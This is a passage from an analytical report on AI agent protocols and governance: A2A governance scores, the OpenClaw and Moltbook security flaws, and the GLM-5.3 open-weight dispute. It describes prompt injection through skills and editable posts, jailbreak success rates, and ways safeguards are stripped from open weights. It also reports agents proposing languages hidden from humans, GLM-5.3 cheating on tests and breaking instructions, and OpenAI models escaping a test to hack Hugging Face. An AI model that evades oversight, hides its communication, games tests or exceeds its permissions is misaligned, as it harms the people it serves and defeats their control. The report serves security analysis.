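*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) examines whether agent protocols can support groups of agents that make decisions together. In its example, five agents must decide whether a planned computer system meets compliance rules. One agent objects that there is no evidence of encryption. The agents cast sealed votes, the objection stays on the record, and a vice-president takes over if the agents' average confidence falls below 0.6.

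Kang and Diponegoro drew on organisational theory, research on multi-agent systems and business standards to derive six requirements that a protocol would have to meet for this. They then scored the specifications of five protocols, as they stood in June 2026, giving 2 points for each requirement fully supported, 1 for partial support and 0 for none, for a maximum of 12. They counted only what the specification itself defines, not what developers could build on top of it.

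The five protocols are MCP, A2A, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) and ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain.

| Requirement | What the protocol must define | MCP | A2A | ACP | ANP | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | How agents join, leave and get roles | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
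| Deliberation | How agents take turns to argue and challenge claims | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Voting | How votes produce a decision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dissent preservation | How minority views stay on the record | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human escalation | When and how a decision goes to a person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audit and replay | Tamper-evident logs that allow someone to reconstruct a decision | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
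| Total out of 12 | | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A2A got its single point because agents can use their cards to declare what they do, and directories can list the agents. A2A has no procedure for admitting an agent to a group or expelling one.

### Testing the scores

A2A's score of zero for human escalation looks too low. A task can pause as "input required" when the remote agent needs more information, or as "authorization required" when it needs permission. One of the specification's examples of needing permission is an agent that must get a person's approval "before a destructive action is taken". If the client is working for another agent, it can pass the request up the chain until it reaches someone who can approve it.

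Kang and Diponegoro do not discuss either state. They considered a similar MCP feature, which lets a server request input from the user, and rejected it because it does not send a group's decision to a human authority under set conditions. They would probably reject "input required" for the same reason. But "authorization required" is a mechanism for getting approval, even though A2A does not define when an agent must use it. It should therefore earn 1 point under their rule for features that meet part of a requirement. It should not earn 2, because the client may get the approval from another agent or service without involving a person.

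The audit scores are inconsistent too. MCP got a point because its sessions keep track of a connection and its tools return structured responses. A2A got none, although its tasks have identifiers, states that can carry a timestamp, and a history. Neither protocol has a tamper-evident log, so they should have received the same score. MCP has since removed its sessions, which were half the basis for its point.

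With both corrections, A2A would score 3 out of 12. That is still low, and the zeros for voting and dissent appear to be right. The comparison is also slightly out of date because, according to Ghumare, ACP merged into A2A in August 2025, ten months before the analysis.

Agents on A2A can be well governed despite the low scores, as Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge. A bank could use its own software to have its agents vote and to keep perfect records, and use A2A only to carry the messages. But the low scores mean that a client cannot assume an unfamiliar agent has such safeguards just because it conforms to the protocol.

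### Whether these functions belong in a protocol

Kang and Diponegoro want a new layer above the existing protocols rather than more features inside them. A2A can carry a vote as ordinary data, but it has no rules for checking whether the vote is valid, so each developer has to invent their own, and an audit tool made for one system won't work with another. Kang and Diponegoro also cite an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which governance rules reduced collusion between agents from 50% to 5.6%. The result is a good reason to want such rules, but it doesn't show that they have to be part of a shared standard.

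The case for a shared standard for voting, deliberation and dissent seems weak. The hotel and the mapping firm have nothing to vote on, and most delegations are probably like theirs. Requiring every A2A program to support voting would make the software more complex for little benefit. Added complexity was also one of the IETF's reasons for keeping wiretapping functions out of its standards. The list of requirements is itself debatable because, as Kang and Diponegoro note, it comes from Western organisational theory and other traditions might produce a different one.

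Human approval and audit, however, have to work across company boundaries. The mapping firm's agent cannot ask the hotel for permission unless both sides use the same signal, and an auditor cannot easily match two companies' records unless both used the same identifiers. A protocol is the natural place to define the signal and the identifiers. Each deployer should probably decide when to ask for approval, since a hotel might want a manager to approve a €500 coach but not a €15 taxi.

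A2A could offer the rest as extensions, optional additions that an agent lists on its card. Kang and Diponegoro think all six requirements could in theory work this way, but by June 2026 they had found no governance extension proposed or built.

### How widely companies use A2A

Ghumare reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A and that its specification has about 25,000 stars on GitHub. Neither number measures use, because a company can announce support without running any A2A agents, and a star is only a bookmark. Lumar's *A2A agent card* gives better evidence. It reports that Microsoft has switched A2A on by default in its agent platforms, and that Amazon and Google offer it in theirs for production use. It lists only announcements for SAP, Salesforce, ServiceNow, Cisco and IBM.

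Lumar could not verify any publisher of Agent Cards on the open web, although website logs show that agents are already looking for them. Most A2A agents therefore seem to run inside companies or on the large cloud platforms, where outsiders cannot yet survey them as researchers have surveyed MCP servers.

Companies that use A2A will run a mix of versions for some time. The project froze version 1.0 in March 2026, but its JavaScript SDK didn't support that version until July. The Agentic AI Foundation, which took over the protocol in August, lists SDKs in six languages, and they are not all released at the same time.

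The five questions have these answers for the protocol and for the mapping firm's agent:

| | A2A | The mapping firm's agent |
|---|---|---|
| What did the publisher open? | The specification and the SDKs' code | The Agent Card |
| Who could inspect it? | Anyone | Anyone for the public card, and only the firm for everything else |
| Who could deploy it? | Anyone | Only the firm, though anyone with an account could send it work |
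| Who could fix or withdraw it? | The project could revise the rules, but each company had to update its own agents | The firm, at any time and without telling its clients |
| What stayed hidden? | How many agents use it, and where | Its model, instructions, memory, tools and suppliers |

### Tracing, attestation and contracts

The specification recommends that agents keep audit trails for sensitive operations but does not require them to. Companies that want more have three main options, but with each they either lose some of the benefits of opacity or spend money.

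Tracing is the least demanding option. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Traceability extension that lets an agent return a log of its steps, each of which is a call to a tool or another agent. If the second agent also supports the extension, its log can be included in the first agent's log. The hotel might learn that the mapping firm's agent consulted a road database and then a third company's traffic agent. This is considerably more information than the "correlation IDs" that Kang and Diponegoro say the extension provides.

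But the firm's agent writes the log itself, so a dishonest firm could leave out a step. The log also records calls rather than instructions, so it might not reveal an order to favour a certain petrol station. An honest log, meanwhile, reveals some of what opacity protects, such as the names of the firm's suppliers. Logs can also leak personal data. Aion, which publishes its own tracing extension, advises developers to record only approved fields and to remove or disguise email addresses and login details. Its extension does not require the remote agent to return trace information, so it helps the firm more than the hotel.

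Attestation means that someone other than the agent vouches for facts about it. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity card that ties an agent to its developer, its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs, with a separate signature for each. The companies that supply the agent's skills and tools would issue credentials for them, replacing the agent's own claims. The agent would also sign a record of every action. Each entry would contain a fingerprint of the one before, so anyone checking the record could detect a later change.

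Somebody has to issue and check all these credentials, which small developers may find hard to afford. An earlier design by the same group stored its records on a blockchain, which added delays and transaction fees and required every participant to share a ledger. InterSAGE does not use a blockchain, but Zou and colleagues have not yet published performance tests, so its running costs are unknown. Attestation also has a limit that better engineering will not remove. It could prove that the mapping firm ran version 4.2 of its software, but the hotel would still need someone to examine version 4.2 and confirm that it chooses routes honestly.

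A draft at the IETF proposes cards that let an agent attest to some facts about itself while withholding others, and prove that it holds the key tied to the card. The mapping firm could then prove that it has a certain security certificate without listing its customers.

The third option is a contract in which the hotel requires the mapping firm to keep all messages and traces for a year, and to let an independent auditor examine its agent's instructions after a complaint. The specification already leaves decisions about keeping messages to such agreements. An auditor bound by confidentiality could look inside hop 4 without revealing the firm's methods to the hotel or competitors. A contract would also make tracing more reliable, because a firm that falsified its logs would be in breach.

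Contracts take time and lawyers to negotiate, and an audit usually comes after the damage. They make sense for a hotel chain that buys thousands of routes a month from one firm, but much less for a planner that finds an unfamiliar agent and gives it a job worth a few cents, the kind of exchange A2A is meant to make easy. For small jobs, the most realistic check may be to occasionally send a request to a second firm as well and compare the routes, though this adds a fee and gives another company the guest's address.

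## OpenClaw and Moltbook: agent software that anyone can run

Most A2A agents seem to run inside companies, whereas anyone can install OpenClaw on their own computer. OpenClaw is an open source personal assistant that the programmer Peter Steinberger started in Vienna in late 2025. Moltbook is a social network where such agents post to each other while people watch. In January 2026, agents on Moltbook began proposing encrypted channels and a language of their own, which revived the fears that GibberLink had raised a year earlier. In the same weeks, security researchers found serious flaws in both projects.

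### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, runs all the time on the user's device. It connects the agent to messaging services the user already has, including WhatsApp, Slack, Signal and iMessage, according to OpenClaw's README. The traveller could text "find me a room in Lisbon", and the agent could look up the dates in the traveller's email, search hotel websites and add the booking to a calendar. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* adds that the agent can shop, read and write files, control desktop applications and remember conversations from months ago.

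Plain text files control much of the agent's behaviour, and both the user and the agent can edit them. One file describes the agent's personality and another its tools. A third sets its "heartbeat", which wakes the agent at intervals so that it can act without a request.

OpenClaw does not include an AI model. *Agents Unleashed*, from early 2026, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus, a commercial model, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight one, as the defaults. Users can choose many others, hosted in the cloud or on their own machines. OpenClaw itself is free, but a company that hosts a model may charge by the amount of text the agent reads and writes. The company can also close a user's account, a risk that users avoid by running a model on their own computer.

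Users extend the agent with "skills", which All Things Open describes as repeatable workflows written as formatted text or program code. A skill for finding hotels might be a page of instructions on which sites to search and how to compare prices. Users can write their own skills, have the agent write them, or download other people's from a public registry called ClawHub.

Even a skill that contains only text can be dangerous, because the agent follows its instructions with the user's permissions. The hotel skill might include the line "first install this price-checking program", with a link to malware. A poisoned tool description from a malicious MCP server works similarly, but an OpenClaw agent may already have access to the user's email, files and passwords.

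### Rapid growth and early flaws

Steinberger created the repository on 24 November 2025. He first named the project Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot after Anthropic objected to the similarity to Claude (Fortune, 2026), and soon afterwards renamed it OpenClaw. By 30 January 2026, the repository had 117,532 stars on GitHub and other developers had made 16,578 copies of the code, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open source projects.

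In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the programmer Willison (2026) named OpenClaw his pick for "most likely to result in a Challenger disaster". He was worried about prompt injection, in which an agent reads text from a stranger, such as an email or a web page, and follows instructions hidden in it.

Researchers were already finding more conventional flaws. In late January, the security company DepthFirst discovered that a malicious website could take control of a user's OpenClaw by stealing its access token, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. SecurityWeek made the flaw public on 3 February.

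SecurityScorecard, another security company, scanned the internet for installations that strangers could reach. According to the blog HackerNoobTips, it found 40,214 installations at 28,663 addresses in 76 countries. SecurityScorecard rated 63% of the installations it observed as vulnerable, and judged that attackers could run their own commands on 12,812. The scan did not measure how many had been attacked.

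Koi, the company that exposed postmark-mcp, audited ClawHub and found a malware campaign, which it named ClawHavoc, in the skills hosted there. An attacker could do this without exploiting a flaw in OpenClaw, as long as users installed skills from strangers.

### Moltbook's open database

Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026. It looks like the forum site Reddit, with topic-based communities, comments and votes. An owner gives an agent the site's instruction file, and the agent then wakes every few hours, reads new posts and decides whether to write anything. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reported that within five days the site claimed to have 1.5 million agents.

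Schlicht said that AI had written all of the site's code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes what the security company found within minutes of browsing the site. The code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser contained a key to its database. Such a key is harmless if the database has rules about which records each visitor may read or change, but Moltbook's had none. Anyone could therefore read:

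- login tokens for all 1.5 million agents
- about 35,000 email addresses
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained passwords for other services

Anyone could also edit any post, and Wiz changed one to prove it. This flaw was arguably worse than the leak, because thousands of agents read the posts and might have followed instructions an attacker inserted.

Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook fixed the last vulnerability just over three hours later, at 01:00. The researcher Jameson O'Reilly had found the problem independently, and 404 Media reported that it let anyone take control of any agent on the site.

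The database also showed that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook did not limit how many agents one person could register or check that an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one with a simple web request. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) puts the later total at more than two million agents and describes the site as having no human users in the loop, which the site required but did not enforce.

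### Proposals for a private language

Platformer describes a Moltbook post about secrecy in which an agent complained that "the humans are screenshotting us". Others then proposed an "agent-only language for private communication". Gizmodo reported suggestions for an end-to-end encrypted platform that people could not read, which one agent claimed to have already built.

The most detailed proposal came from an agent named SendItHighor. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes how the agent criticised English as wordy, ambiguous and inefficient to process, and proposed a system of 256 logical symbols with a concise grammar. Other agents interpreted its messages, suggested improvements and extended the system to controlling household and industrial devices. The paper calls this "language encryption" and treats it as something that groups of agents develop spontaneously to be more efficient.

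Both parts of that description are doubtful. The system had no key, so it was an encoding, not encryption, and if other agents could work out its messages from public posts, a person with a language model probably could too. Whether it was spontaneous depends on who was behind the account, which was hard to establish on Moltbook.

### How much of it people prompted

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, investigated several of the most widely shared screenshots. He traced some to people's marketing accounts and found that others showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

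Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, attempted a broader test, using 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments that 55,932 agents made over 14 days. An OpenClaw agent wakes on a schedule, so if its owner leaves it alone it should post at fairly regular intervals. A person can tell it to post at any time. For each agent with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

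Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have an average of 4 hours and a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a CoV of about 1.3. Li classed agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a CoV above 1.0 as human-influenced.

Fewer than a fifth of the agents in the sample (9,838) had enough posts to classify. Of these, 15.3% were classified as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

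The estimated autonomous share is probably too low, because an agent may decide not to post when it wakes. If it posts at random on a fraction p of its wake-ups, its expected CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on one wake-up in four would have a CoV of about 0.87 without any human involvement. It would have to post on more than three in four to count as autonomous. Random skipping alone should not push an agent's CoV above 1.0, but its owner could do so by turning off the laptop for a weekend.

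Li tested the method mainly by using an outage. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after the breach, and when it returned on 3 February every agent needed new login details. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li takes as evidence that people were operating them. But Li explains a rise in regular posters over the following days by saying that these agents needed no manual reconfiguration, which contradicts the premise of the test. Two other signals, the wording of posts and the owners' Twitter accounts, had no significant relation to timing. The study is good evidence that people influenced a lot of Moltbook, but 54.8% is a rough figure.

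Li also looked for the origins of six themes that had made headlines, including claims of consciousness and a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. None began with a clearly autonomous agent, and Li attributed four of them to people. Li rated the theme of secret languages "mixed". Li could not classify its first author from timing, and its share of posts fell only from 0.75% before the outage to 0.48% after it, whereas the share of anti-human manifestos fell sevenfold. The study therefore does not show that people wrote most of the secret-language posts.

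Other researchers found more immediate dangers in posts that anyone could read. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) reports that Jiang and colleagues rated 27% of 44,000 posts as harmful. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites Manik, who found language urging some action in 18.4% of posts. Much of that was surely innocent, but Li cites a Simula Research Laboratory study that found prompt injections in 2.6% of content. An agent with access to its owner's email can do harm by following one such post, which can be written in plain English.

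### Encrypted channels that people built

Several encrypted channels for agents existed. The best known on Moltbook was Claude Connect, which an agent named Eudaemon_0 persistently promoted. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* reports that Eudaemon_0's human user created the app, and describes the promotion as "excessive AI loyalty", perhaps with some direct human control.

davemorin's *ClawLink* was a similar tool with end-to-end encryption. Its developer, Dave Morin, later helped launch the foundation that runs OpenClaw. Molt Directory's *clawchat* listing describes a program that connects OpenClaw agents directly, without a central server. All three were products that people offered openly to other people's agents.

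There is little evidence that agents used them. Eudaemon_0 mentioned a "private conversation" with another agent, and Astral Codex Ten guesses that it took place on Claude Connect. But Moltbook had its own private messages, so the conversation could just as easily have happened there. A third-party store shows "2+ downloads" for x3haloed's *moltcomm* (2026), a specification for signed messages between agents, though people could also have got it elsewhere.

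The best-documented private channel is Moltbook's own, where agents held thousands of conversations. The site didn't encrypt them, so its operator could read them all, as could everyone else until Wiz's report.

Even with working encryption, an owner could still inspect the messages on their own machine, as a bank can with TLS traffic to its own servers, because OpenClaw stores transcripts on the user's computer. But an agent with permission to change files might alter the transcripts, and an owner with 88 agents is unlikely to read much of them.

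### What outsiders found in OpenClaw's code

Steinberger argues that OpenClaw became safer quickly because it is open. In OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, he reports that the project received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The maintainers published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical.

The volunteers spend a lot of time on invalid reports. Steinberger's examples include "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" (remote code execution, an attacker's ability to run programs on someone else's machine). But the maintainers themselves decide which reports are invalid, and Anthropic also responded to OX Security with "expected behaviour". The 535 advisories the maintainers have published, almost five a day, are firmer evidence. They strongly support the "many eyes" argument, but they also show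 how much was wrong with software that people had already connected to their email.

Steinberger also objects to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and caused serious failures. He says the researchers disabled the safeguards, gave the agents broad access and then presented the results as typical. He adds that OpenClaw is designed for one trusted person per agent, so anyone who shares an agent also shares its access. That describes the design fairly, but strangers can reach even an unshared agent by sending an email that it reads.

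Outsiders also built defences. The Cloud Security Alliance published a list of threats and the source files where each one arises, which was possible only because the code is public. SecureMac's *The Clawdbot / Moltbot / OpenClaw Fiasco* mentions SecureClaw, an attempt to make the software safer for ordinary users. NVIDIA released a package that runs OpenClaw in a more restricted environment.

The project itself made several changes, which OpenClaw's *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading* explains:

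- ClawHub scans plugins and skills, and OpenClaw refuses to install a release from ClawHub that moderators have quarantined as malicious.
- When the agent asks permission to run a command, OpenClaw looks for other commands hidden inside it. A harmless-looking instruction to open a shell can contain one that deletes files.
- Automated checks look for 148 patterns based on earlier flaws and reviews, so that developers don't repeat the same mistakes.

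The project acknowledges that each safeguard has limits. Users can still install plugins from elsewhere, and people who get too many permission requests stop reading them and switch them off. ClawHub's scanner also raises false alarms. In one month, the team closed more than 700 moderation issues, and about 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged.

### Why fixes did not reach everyone

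Moltbook's flaw took three hours to fix, while OpenClaw's took much longer to clear from people's machines. Moltbook's operator could protect every user at once by fixing the only copy of the site, and could force every agent to log in again after the outage. The faster fix was not due to greater openness, since Wiz found the exposed key without the site's source code.

Nobody can force OpenClaw users to update. The MIT licence lets anyone keep running an old version, and the documentation in OpenClaw's repository describes updating as a command that the user runs. Keeping up also took effort. The project shipped 106 releases in 230 days, according to *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026), so a user who updated once a month would have been about 14 releases behind before each update.

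Security features can protect people who never read a security guide, but only if they are on by default. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, included a sandbox, a restricted space for running untrusted code. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, reports that the sandbox is off by default and that the new password store does not encrypt passwords on disk. The release also lets several people share one agent session in the cloud. By Steinberger's reasoning, colleagues who share a session also share the agent's access.

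The answers to the five questions differ mostly on who could fix the software:

| | OpenClaw | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| What did the publisher open? | The source code, under the MIT licence | Public posts and the instruction file for agents |
| Who could inspect it? | Anyone, and hundreds of valid reports followed | Anyone could read posts, and Wiz could read the database by accident |
| Who could deploy it? | Anyone with a computer and access to a model | Only Moltbook ran the site, but anyone could add agents |
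| Who could fix or withdraw it? | The project could publish fixes, but each user had to install them | Moltbook, for everyone at once |
| What stayed hidden? | Each agent's instructions, memory and private messages | Whether a person or an AI had written a post |

### Control and restrictions by late 2026

Steinberger announced in February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI and would transfer OpenClaw to an independent foundation (Willison, 2026). The OpenClaw Foundation, a US nonprofit, launched in July with a small paid staff. OpenClaw's *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation* names the University of Michigan as its largest donor and OpenAI as another major one. Red Hat announced its own sponsorship in September (Watt, 2026). Steinberger still makes the main decisions, "especially the technical ones", so one OpenAI employee has a great deal of influence over software that the foundation calls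 neutral ground. The MIT licence limits what he could do with that influence, since anyone unhappy with the project's direction can fork the code.

*Form Without Function* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 10 March that Meta had acquired Moltbook. Meta can change the site's rules or close it, but has no control over the agents that used it.

The restrictions on OpenClaw have mainly been advice. According to the security company Penligent, Microsoft recommended treating it as untrusted code and trying it only in an isolated environment, using separate accounts with few permissions. In May, the cryptocurrency site Blockchain News (2026) referred in passing to a ban in China that it said was still in effect, but this is weak evidence of how far any ban extended.

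Such measures cover the machines an employer manages, and a government could also pressure the companies that supply commercial models. Neither would much affect someone who runs OpenClaw at home with a downloaded model. By July the foundation reported 4.5 million new OpenClaw agents a week, a figure that does not show how many remained in use or which models they ran on.

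## Open-weight models: the 2026 dispute and how far it applies to protocols

Someone who runs OpenClaw at home with a downloaded model doesn't need an account with an AI company, so no AI company can read their requests or cut them off. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, released GLM-5.3, a downloadable model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic warned in September that attackers could easily get around the model's safeguards. Nvidia and other companies had argued since July that open weights make software more secure. Some of these arguments apply equally to open protocols, but the main argument for withholding weights does not.

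### GLM-5.3's staged release

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By Z.ai's own figures, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known vulnerabilities, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can develop exploits (working attacks on real vulnerabilities). Finding vulnerabilities gives defenders much of what they need, because they can usually fix a flaw once they know where it is, but attackers also need to develop an exploit.

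The company announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for about two weeks. Z.ai wrote in a statement quoted by traeai that the model's abilities could help defenders but "also create clear dual-use risks", meaning that attackers could use them too. Selected security partners tested the model first. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, as saying that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use them for any purpose.

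The partners had two weeks to find flaws in their own software before criminals got the model. But some organisations need much longer to install a fix, as the slow patching of Heartbleed showed.

Z.ai also planned to restrict the most sensitive cyber functions at first to partners and verified users, under what KrASIA calls a "trusted access" program. This limit can work on Z.ai's own service, but someone with a copy of the weights has no reason to go through verification.

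### What Anthropic tested

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic on 29 September, compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. It had offered the model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 also has strong abilities of this kind, and that Z.ai released it "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse".

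Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), an AI-written summary of press coverage, reports that Flash, a lighter version of the model, built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

To test the safeguards, Anthropic's researchers simulated attackers who used simple techniques to get the model to help with malicious tasks. The techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time, but none worked against "safeguarded" Claude models.

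Even the low end of that range offers little protection, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds 64% of the time and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in three attempts = 1 − (1 − 0.64)³ ≈ 95%

Real attempts are not fully independent, since a request that fails once may be more likely to fail again. But an attacker running an open-weight model on a private computer can keep trying unobserved, whereas the provider of a closed model can notice repeated attempts and close the account.

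The comparison with Claude is a fair measure of what an attacker faces with each product, but it doesn't show that Claude's own training to refuse is stronger. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of the training are in the weights. Screening and monitoring are normally separate programs that someone who downloads the weights can leave out. Anthropic's customers cannot leave them out, because Claude runs behind whatever checks Anthropic chooses. Someone who stole Claude's weights could also run them without those checks.

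Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 is capable. Fasano and colleagues cite a 17 September assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to write exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

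*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests AI models, found GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks but also violated instructions. A model that cheats on a test may be less skilled than its score suggests, and an honest company that uses it as an agent can't be sure it will stay within its instructions.

These tests all measure what the model can do, so they cannot show how many criminals have used it or how many of those criminals would have failed with another tool.

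### The case for open weights

The best-known defence of open weights came before GLM-5.3. On 27 July, another Chinese company, Moonshot, released its Kimi K3 model for download. The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the model rivalled those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that people in the industry worried about a crackdown. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met US senators the next day and told reporters, "we need open weight for security, we need open weight for safety". Anthropic's report came two months later, but his argument applies to it.

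Nvidia and its allies made the case more fully in two public letters. The first emphasised that open weights make advanced AI more accessible and easier to adapt. The second argued that "blanket restrictions" would weaken defenders and leave everyone dependent on a few closed providers. For example, a hospital that relies on a closed model to check its software loses that protection if the provider raises its prices or closes the hospital's account.

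In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2 (the predecessor of GLM-5.3), to help defend itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The article also mentions Antares, a set of open-weight models that Cisco released for finding vulnerabilities in code.

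Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that Delangue's claim was overstated. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences. OpenClaw's history supports Papadatos, because its fixes came out quickly but took much longer to reach users' machines. A model that finds flaws faster doesn't remove that delay and may lengthen the queue of fixes.

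The two sides agree on some points. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, and the second letter objects to blanket restrictions, a position compatible with testing a model before release. They disagree about whether a developer should publish the weights of a model with these skills even after testing it.

### Who profits

Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and free competitors take customers from them. *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI* (Hsiao, 2026) cites a report that both companies were lobbying for tighter controls. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models with advanced cyber skills.

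Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, and The Straits Times points out that cheaper models let customers spend more of their money on hardware. The first letter had 25 signatories, which did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). KrASIA reports that shares in Hong Kong-listed Z.ai had risen more than 2,000% between January and late June, helped by the success of GLM-5.2.

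Commercial interest is a reason to check these claims, but some are easier to check than others. Anyone with suitable hardware can download GLM-5.3 and repeat Anthropic's tests on it. Repeating them on Claude for comparison is harder because Anthropic decides who may test its models and can close a tester's account. Huang's claim is even harder to check because it is a general prediction about security, made without measurements.

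Huang has since left Nvidia. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) quotes a Financial Times report that his departure could weaken the development of open models. That might mean fewer releases, but it does not affect models people have already downloaded.

### Why nobody can recall a model

A model's weights are files, and once people have copied them, the developer cannot delete the copies or learn who has them. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users. A determined user can still get a copy from someone who saved it or posted it elsewhere.

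Flaws in open-weight models are also harder to correct. If Anthropic finds a flaw in a closed model, it can change the model for every customer at once, as Moltbook's operator could with its website. Z.ai can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Honest users probably will, but someone who benefits from the flaw has no reason to. Other companies may also have built the flawed version into their products.

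The developer also can't keep the model's abilities at the level it tested. Abdullahi writes in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai's approach shows how post-training (further training of an existing model) can produce stronger coding skills without a new underlying model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can continue that training. An assessment before release therefore has to consider what other people could train the model to do, as well as what it can already do.

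Keeping weights private is not a complete safeguard either, because someone might steal them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025, but they warn that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

The answers to the five questions are almost opposite for the two models that Anthropic compared:

| | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
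|---|---|---|
| What did the publisher open? | The weights | Access for selected defenders |
| Who could inspect it? | Anyone able to run it, and several outside groups did | Anthropic and those it admitted |
| Who could deploy it? | Selected partners at first, then anyone | Only those Anthropic admitted |
| Who could fix or withdraw it? | Z.ai could publish a new version but not recall copies | Anthropic, for everyone at once |
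| What stayed hidden? | Who runs it, and for what | The weights |

### How people remove safeguards

A model learns to refuse harmful requests through training, which adjusts its weights, and more training can reverse those adjustments. Bengio and colleagues note that people can train a model further for a harmful purpose, undo its earlier safety training, or delete the parts of the accompanying code that block misuse. Most users have neither the skill nor the motive to do this, but only one person has to, because that person can then share the altered model. Le Fil IA reports that versions of GLM-5.3 without its restrictions already circulate online, but the report is an AI-written summary and therefore weak evidence.

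Researchers are trying to make models that resist such changes. One method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times more effective at preventing harmful retraining than defences added afterwards, although the model may also lose some useful abilities. OpenAI used some of these techniques for the open-weight models it released in 2025, then trained copies to misbehave and reported that the copies did not reach its high-risk thresholds. It is still uncertain whether such defences would withstand real attackers.

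Filtering would have been an odd choice for GLM-5.3, because Z.ai wanted the model to be good at finding vulnerabilities. Attackers and defenders need mostly the same knowledge, so it's hard to remove what helps attackers without also removing what helps defenders. Filtering seems better suited to fields where few honest users need the dangerous material.

### What researchers gain

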